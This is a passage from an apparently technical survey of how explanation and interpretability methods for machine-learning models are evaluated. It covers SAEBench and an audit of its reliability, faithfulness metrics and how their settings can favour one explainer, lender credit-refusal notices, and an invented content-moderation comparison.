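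On the private test, the hybrid has a better average CPR than the older method (1.83 against 1.59) but the same average CMD (0.03) across the three combinations of task and model that Mondorf and colleagues entered. The summary by Arad and colleagues makes the improvement in CMD look larger, apparently because it compares the new methods' private scores with the older methods' public ones. Mondorf and colleagues also chose the settings for part of the hybrid by minimising CMD minus CPR on the validation data. A private test set prevents people from tuning a method to particular test sentences, but they can still optimise it for the metrics.

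On the concept track, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. For Llama-3.1, this raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to about 84%. The one version the team entered for the carry made no difference. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can learn to compute the variable itself, even if the model never does. The private test set can't rule this out, because such a function would also work on new examples. One possible check is to train the same function on a model with random weights. If it still finds the variable, a good score is weak evidence that the trained model computes it.

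### What SAEBench measures

When the features come from an SAE, the choice of SAE is another decision that affects the explanation. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight scores:

| Score | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones? |
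| Automated interpretability | Do machine-written labels predict when the features are active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a few, identify a concept such as positive sentiment? |
| Absorption | Does a feature for words starting with S miss some of them because other features have taken them over? |
| RAVEL | Can an edit make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French? |
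| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Does deleting the features for gender stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the features for one profession harm the recognition of that profession only? |
| Unlearning | Can someone remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and leave the rest? |

Before SAEBench, SAE designers mainly tried to rebuild the activations accurately with few active features. Karvonen and colleagues showed that pursuing this goal can favour the wrong design. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested groups, were slightly worse at rebuilding the activations but did best on five of the eight scores at the usual numbers of active features.

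SCR and TPP require choosing how many features to delete, and Karvonen and colleagues report results for between 5 and 500. "TPP top-50" means the test deletes the 50 features most relevant to a class.

### An audit of SAEBench

David Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, tested six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026). He began by scoring one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that one run of each can reliably detect:

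| Score | Average | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. With TPP top-50, one SAE could score 0.09 and another 0.16 without any real difference between them. The sae-probes test is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which probably explains much of its stability.

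Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs during training, because a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. A reasonable score should rise as an SAE learns, but TPP top-500 and SCR top-500 both fell. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even when the test deleted only ten features.

He then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure directly how well an SAE had found them. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations and correlated each benchmark score with how closely the SAE's features matched the true ones:

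| Score | Few features used | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With ten deleted features, TPP scores were unrelated to the SAEs' true quality. SCR did well on average at that setting, but it scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above an ideal SAE that Chanin built from the true features. With 500 deleted features, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. Sparse probing followed true quality much better, but with 16 features, nearly every SAE identified single known features with over 99% accuracy, even though some SAEs were much better than others.

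People who develop SAEs usually compare small variations of one design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On only seven of 34 measures were the differences between variants clearly larger than the noise. Four of the seven measure how well the SAE rebuilds the activations, and the other three are the overall RAVEL score and sae-probes with one and with five features. On several other measures, including SCR with five or ten deleted features, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so a developer who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the random seed.

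The measures also agreed less on similar SAEs. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. A correlation over four items is very rough, but the low average fits the other evidence that most measures can't rank similar SAEs.

Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. His results on training and on similar SAEs come from one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The artificial data can't be used to check automated interpretability or RAVEL, because both need real language. Even so, a score that gets worse with training needs a good explanation before anyone relies on it.

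The scores remain in use. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) still reports TPP top-20. Another benchmark, *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), treats SAEBench's interpretability scores as "ground truth". It compares a feature's activity in pairs of contrasting stories, so it needs no language model as a judge. Gulko and colleagues tuned the weight of one term in their score to match SAEBench more closely, which raised the share of SAE pairs ranked in the same order from 70% to 77%. This shows that CE-Bench can approximate SAEBench's rankings, but the tuning also rewards reproducing any faults in SAEBench's scores.

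### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Automated labelling scores can fail to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights, a problem that rerunning the scoring can't reveal. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were ones that activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. On the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one.

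A random network can't have learned any concepts, but its activations are still similar each time the same token occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "river". The label "the word river" predicts this feature very well and gets a high score, although the feature doesn't reflect anything learned in training. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

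Heap and colleagues found one difference between the trained and random models that the labelling scores do not reflect. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they were still active on only one or a few tokens. The researchers recommend always including a randomised model in the comparison, in the same role as the random scores in ERASER's tables.

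A high labelling score also doesn't guarantee that an SAE is useful. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and compared their automated interpretability with how well their features steered the model. Kendall's tau was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was stronger among SAEs with around 50 active features per token (tau = 0.54) and disappeared among those with several hundred. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues used only the features that were best for steering.

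### SHAP on SAE features

Explainers designed for words can also be applied to a set of features, to estimate which ones mattered for a particular output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found only a weak correlation between SHAP's scores and the effects of altering features. It also includes a test with pairs of original and edited sentences. The researchers either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the one word that carried a sentence's sentiment. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones.

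The measure was AUROC, the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. The model did react to the deletions, since its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. The researchers suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. SHAP is therefore likely to be of little help in finding out what a model lost when a word was deleted.

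In the same study, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects. Here too, agreement between methods did not indicate faithfulness.

The study's design may explain part of the poor match, because the explainers were applied to a small classifier that the researchers had trained on the features, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preferences. If the classifier and GPT-2 use the features differently, SHAP could be right about the classifier and still fail the test. Explaining GPT-2's own logits would remove this doubt. The study also covers only one model, one SAE, one layer and one task, so the difference between insertions and deletions needs to be replicated in other settings.

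## Choosing a criterion and reporting the comparison

Most people who compare explainers choose a metric that others have used. This makes results easier to compare, but over time it can turn a convention into a definition of a good explanation. Suppose a scoring library deletes words by default. Its users report the resulting scores, and the explainer that scores best becomes the recommended one. Researchers then design new explainers to score even higher, though the library's developers may have chosen deletion only because it was easy to program.

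### How a convention becomes a definition

Some researchers say they chose a metric because it was common. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained a text classifier together with a network that selects the highlights. They call evaluating faithfulness an open problem, but trained for comprehensiveness and sufficiency because of the "prevalence" of these metrics in the literature. They give the same reason for highlighting a fixed percentage of the tokens. Their best version beat the strongest earlier systems by an average of 32.9% on a combined score that includes both metrics. Training also changed the classifier, which may have learned to lose confidence whenever the highlighted words are missing. Part of the gain could therefore resemble the score inflation that Hsia and colleagues produced on purpose.

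Zhou and Shah write that a metric's quality can be "loosely inferred from its adoption by the community". They also delete words because this is popular, though they acknowledge that it can produce out-of-distribution inputs. But they also give a better reason for using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which is that removing several words can reveal evidence that appears twice in a text. They point out that every metric defines an explainer, the one with the best possible score. Every explainer also defines a metric, so anyone who wants LIME to win can define quality as closeness to LIME's scores.

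How widely a metric is used is not a reliable guide to its quality. Zhou and Shah examined monotonicity, a metric that adds words to an empty text, from the least to the most important, and gives a higher score when the model's confidence rises steadily. Random importance scores did best (0.599), ahead of the plain gradient (0.521) and LIME (0.342). A good explanation ranks words that count against the prediction lowest, so adding them first makes confidence fall before it rises, and the fall lowers the score. Earlier papers had often ignored this problem. The flaw doesn't put random scores ahead in every study, however. In the test by Chan, Kong and Liang, monotonicity was usually higher for real explanations than for random ones.

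A metric can also keep its name while its formula changes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports comprehensiveness "following" ERASER, but divides the fall in confidence by the original confidence. This can change which explainer wins, as in this invented example with two texts:

| | Text 1, confidence 0.9 | Text 2, confidence 0.5 | Average fall | Average fall divided by confidence |
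|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | falls by 0.60 | falls by 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Explainer B | falls by 0.30 | falls by 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Guo and colleagues, who trained a network on ten faithfulness metrics, go as far as calling the explanation that is best on all ten a "ground truth". They observed that researchers have no true explanations to compare with, so they used widely adopted metrics instead.

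Researchers often take a metric's settings from earlier studies as well. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how much this matters for images. They collected 18 combinations of common settings for a deletion test, which differ in how many pixels each step removes, what replaces them and whether the software rescales the attributions. They then searched for settings that favour a particular explainer. These are the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where lower is better:

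| Settings chosen to favour | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each explainer can win with settings that a reviewer would probably accept. Even three honest teams that copied their settings from different papers could each report a different winner. But some of the gaps are small, and on the other three datasets the search didn't find a winning setting for every explainer.

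There is still little evidence for the whole chain from default to definition. A few papers justify a metric by its popularity, but nobody seems to have counted how many do so without giving another reason. In the closest survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, questioned 34 researchers and practitioners. When choosing an explanation method, 47.1% had considered its popularity and 29.4% whether rigorous research supported it. These answers are about explanation methods, and people may choose metrics more carefully.

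Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. These percentages are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of only 25.

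Conventions can also change. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* uses soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which partially mask tokens instead of deleting them whole, and a scoring library has since adopted this kind of metric. But the soft versions still measure the effects of removing the important words and of keeping only those words, so they don't help anyone decide which of the two effects matters.

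### The three parts of a faithfulness test

In 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proposed a way to make that decision. They first define disagreement between tests. Two tests are rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, one test scores the first explanation better and the other scores the second better. They used the four-feature model described earlier to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to each other.

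A single reversal makes two tests rank-non-equivalent, even if they agree on 99% of real texts. Shanklin and colleagues' proof is therefore compatible with the strong average agreement that Saifullah and colleagues found between several removal metrics on document models. But the proof rules out treating the tests as interchangeable.

Shanklin and colleagues then divide a test into three parts. The first is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs x′ that the tester compares with the original x. The second is a rule for what counts as a favourable response from the model. The third is a way to combine the responses into one score. With s for the model's score for the class it predicted, some familiar tests look like this:

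| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the text with only the highlighted words | high s(x′) − s(x) | none needed |
| Comprehensiveness | the text without the highlighted words | high s(x) − s(x′) | none needed |
| AOPC comprehensiveness | the same, for several numbers of words | high s(x) − s(x′) | average |
| Infidelity | randomly altered texts | small squared difference between the predicted and actual change | average |
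| Faithfulness correlation | texts without random groups of words | larger falls for groups with higher total attributions | correlation |

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explainer gives the word "superb" a score of 0.30. With "superb" alone, the probability is 0.85. Sufficiency, with ERASER's sign reversed so that higher is better, is 0.85 − 0.90 = −0.05. Without "superb", the probability is 0.70. For infidelity, the explainer predicted a fall of 0.30 and the actual fall was 0.20, so this comparison contributes −(0.20 − 0.30)² = −0.01, and a full test would average many such terms.

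Sufficiency tests whether the words an explanation selects are enough for the prediction. The explanation's scores matter only for choosing which altered text the model receives. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict what happens when the text changes, and it uses the same altered texts for every explanation. An explainer can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in this form and checked that each new version ranks all explanations in the same order as the original. The framework covers only tests that alter the input of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model, and interventions on a model's internal parts.

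### Explaining why a lender refused credit

Shanklin and colleagues show how a setting can narrow the choice of test, using the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a machine-learning model made the decision, the notice is therefore an explanation that must be faithful to the model. Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026 left this requirement in place.

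They examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two risk scores among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a faithfulness test:

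- **Comparisons:** random groups of the applicant's factors take the values of the reference profile, with the same weighting of groups as in Kernel SHAP.
- **Favourable response:** the risk score falls further when a group contains more of the factors in the notice.
- **Combination:** the correlation between the two.

They prove that, among notices of the same length, this test gives the best score to exactly those that the bank's procedure would select.

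The first choice to justify is the reference profile. Suppose every percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.02 to the risk score, and every missing year of credit history adds 0.15. An applicant uses 90% of the available credit and has a three-year history:

| Reference profile | Share of credit use | Share of credit history | First reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just good enough for approval: 50% in use, 4 years | 0.80 | 0.15 | credit use |
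| Very favourable: 40% in use, 15 years | 1.00 | 1.80 | credit history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. In this invented case, the second notice would lead the applicant to wait for a longer history, although people with nearly the same history get credit. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

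The rules support this choice less firmly than its purpose does. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants. Lenders may use either method or a different one.

The second choice is how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4 together but not at all separately:

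| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But if the credit use figure in the applicant's file is wrong, correcting it would lower the score more than fixing either of the other two, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

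Ranking factors by the last column isn't always better. Suppose the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, improving only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting doesn't determine which ranking to use. The dispute is about what a principal reason is, so more mathematics is unlikely to settle it, but a regulator could. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two parts of the test, the favourable response and the combination, for future work.

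### Whether one correct measure is still to be found

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. All the tests they rewrote require an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine what that claim is. If they are right, a search for the one correct metric will fail.

Hsia and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider comprehensiveness and sufficiency unfit to be benchmarks, but they compare work on faithfulness with earlier work on privacy. Researchers proposed and criticised many definitions of privacy before arriving at differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. On this view, today's disagreement about faithfulness may only mean that the field is young.

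The best argument for incompleteness doesn't depend on the framework. When a tool highlights a word, the highlight could mean that the prediction depended on the word or that the word was enough for it. In "not bad, great", different words fit these two meanings, and nothing about the model determines which meaning the user had in mind.

Guo and colleagues' attempt to unify ten metrics also has this problem. The condition in their proof, that groups of features with higher total scores have at least as large an effect, can fail even without negation. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so features 1 and 2 must have higher scores than features 3 and 4. But removing features 1 and 2 together lowers it by 14, while removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, so no set of scores can satisfy the condition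 for both single features and pairs.

The rewritten tests are weaker evidence because Shanklin and colleagues admit only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs for altered inputs. We would expect tests chosen this way to share a standard of accuracy. Their framework doesn't cover disagreement about what "faithful" means, and someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject that standard.

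Differential privacy is also a less clear precedent than it seems. It succeeded because it made one claim precise and guaranteed it, but its users still have to choose the size of the factor and decide whether "one person's data" means a single record or everything the person ever contributed. It also doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. For example, a company can publish differentially private statistics about data it had no right to collect.

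For highlights and token scores, the view that faithfulness is incompletely specified therefore seems more convincing. Still, once people have agreed on a claim, a good test should be hard to pass without making the claim true. Hsia and colleagues are right that current tests lack this property, which differential privacy has, and Shanklin and colleagues' framework doesn't ensure it. A classifier in Hsia and colleagues' wrapper would get excellent scores even on a carefully justified comprehensiveness test, because the test uses only the model's outputs.

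### A comparison for a content-moderation team

Suppose a social network has a classifier that hides a comment when the predicted probability of a personal attack is at least 0.8. Moderators review appeals, and a team wants to show the moderators the three words that mattered most to each decision. The team is considering LIME, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

The team first writes down the claim the highlights will express: the classifier would not have hidden the comment without these three words. This claim could turn out to be false, whereas "these words were important" is almost too vague to be wrong. Testing whether a word is sufficient doesn't check this claim, because in a comment with two insults, either one may be enough to get it hidden. Comparing the highlights with the words that moderators marked doesn't check it either.

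The claim determines most of the test. The team takes 1,000 hidden comments, replaces the three highlighted words in each and counts how many comments then score below 0.8. Replacing three random words in each comment provides a baseline. A 20-word comment has only 1,140 sets of three words, so the team can also try them all and see how often any three words would have worked. If that is all moderators need to know, the team could show them a set found this way and skip the explainers, as Zhou and Shah's argument suggests.

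The claim doesn't determine what should replace the missing words, so the team tries three options. These are invented results, as the share of comments that fall below 0.8:

| Replacement | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Random words | Best three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 57% | 60% | 9% | 88% |
| Mask token | 58% | 59% | 61% | 14% | 85% |
| Neutral word | 49% | 56% | 51% | 6% | 79% |

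The team also reruns LIME with five random seeds, and the results vary by up to four percentage points. Any part of the test that involves training also needs to be rerun with new seeds. In one of Hsia and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator model's accuracy varied by 10 to 13 points across four seeds.

With these results, the team should not name a winner. A different explainer leads with each replacement, and two of the three leads are no larger than the noise. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest averaging each explainer's rank over all accepted settings, which makes it harder to pick settings that favour one of them. Averaging would put occlusion first here, with an average rank of 1.7 compared with 2.0 for Integrated Gradients and 2.3 for LIME, but occlusion leads only with the mask token, and by just two points. The team can still report that all three explainers do far better than random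 words, and choose among them by how much computation each needs.

It could name a winner if one explainer led by more than the noise with every replacement. It could also name one if, before the test, it had chosen neutral words as the right comparison and explained that they keep the comments readable. Integrated Gradients would then lead by five points. With 1,000 comments, the margin of error for such a difference is about four points, so a second sample would be wise. Choosing neutral words after seeing the table would repeat what Wickstrøm and colleagues' search did.

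None of this shows that the highlights help moderators. The last item on Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for papers is a test with real users in the intended setting. For this team, that means checking whether moderators restore more wrongly hidden comments with highlights than without them.

For the written report, the team could adapt the form in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which was designed for papers that introduce a metric. The form has fields for the property the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, how someone could game it, when it fails and which metric takes priority if two conflict. The team should add a field for whether higher or lower scores are better. The form lacks one, and the paper's own completed card for the deletion curve treats a high area under the curve as a good score, although a low one is better.

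Finally, the team releases the explanations, including those from the settings and seeds that made its preferred explainer look worse. Each record needs the comment's identifier, the tokens and their scores, the class and kind of output explained, the model's output for the baseline and the random seed. An accompanying file lists the versions of the model and software, the number of copies LIME made and what replaced the missing words. If the comments are private, the team can run the same comparison on a public dataset such as HateXplain and release those files so that others can check the method.
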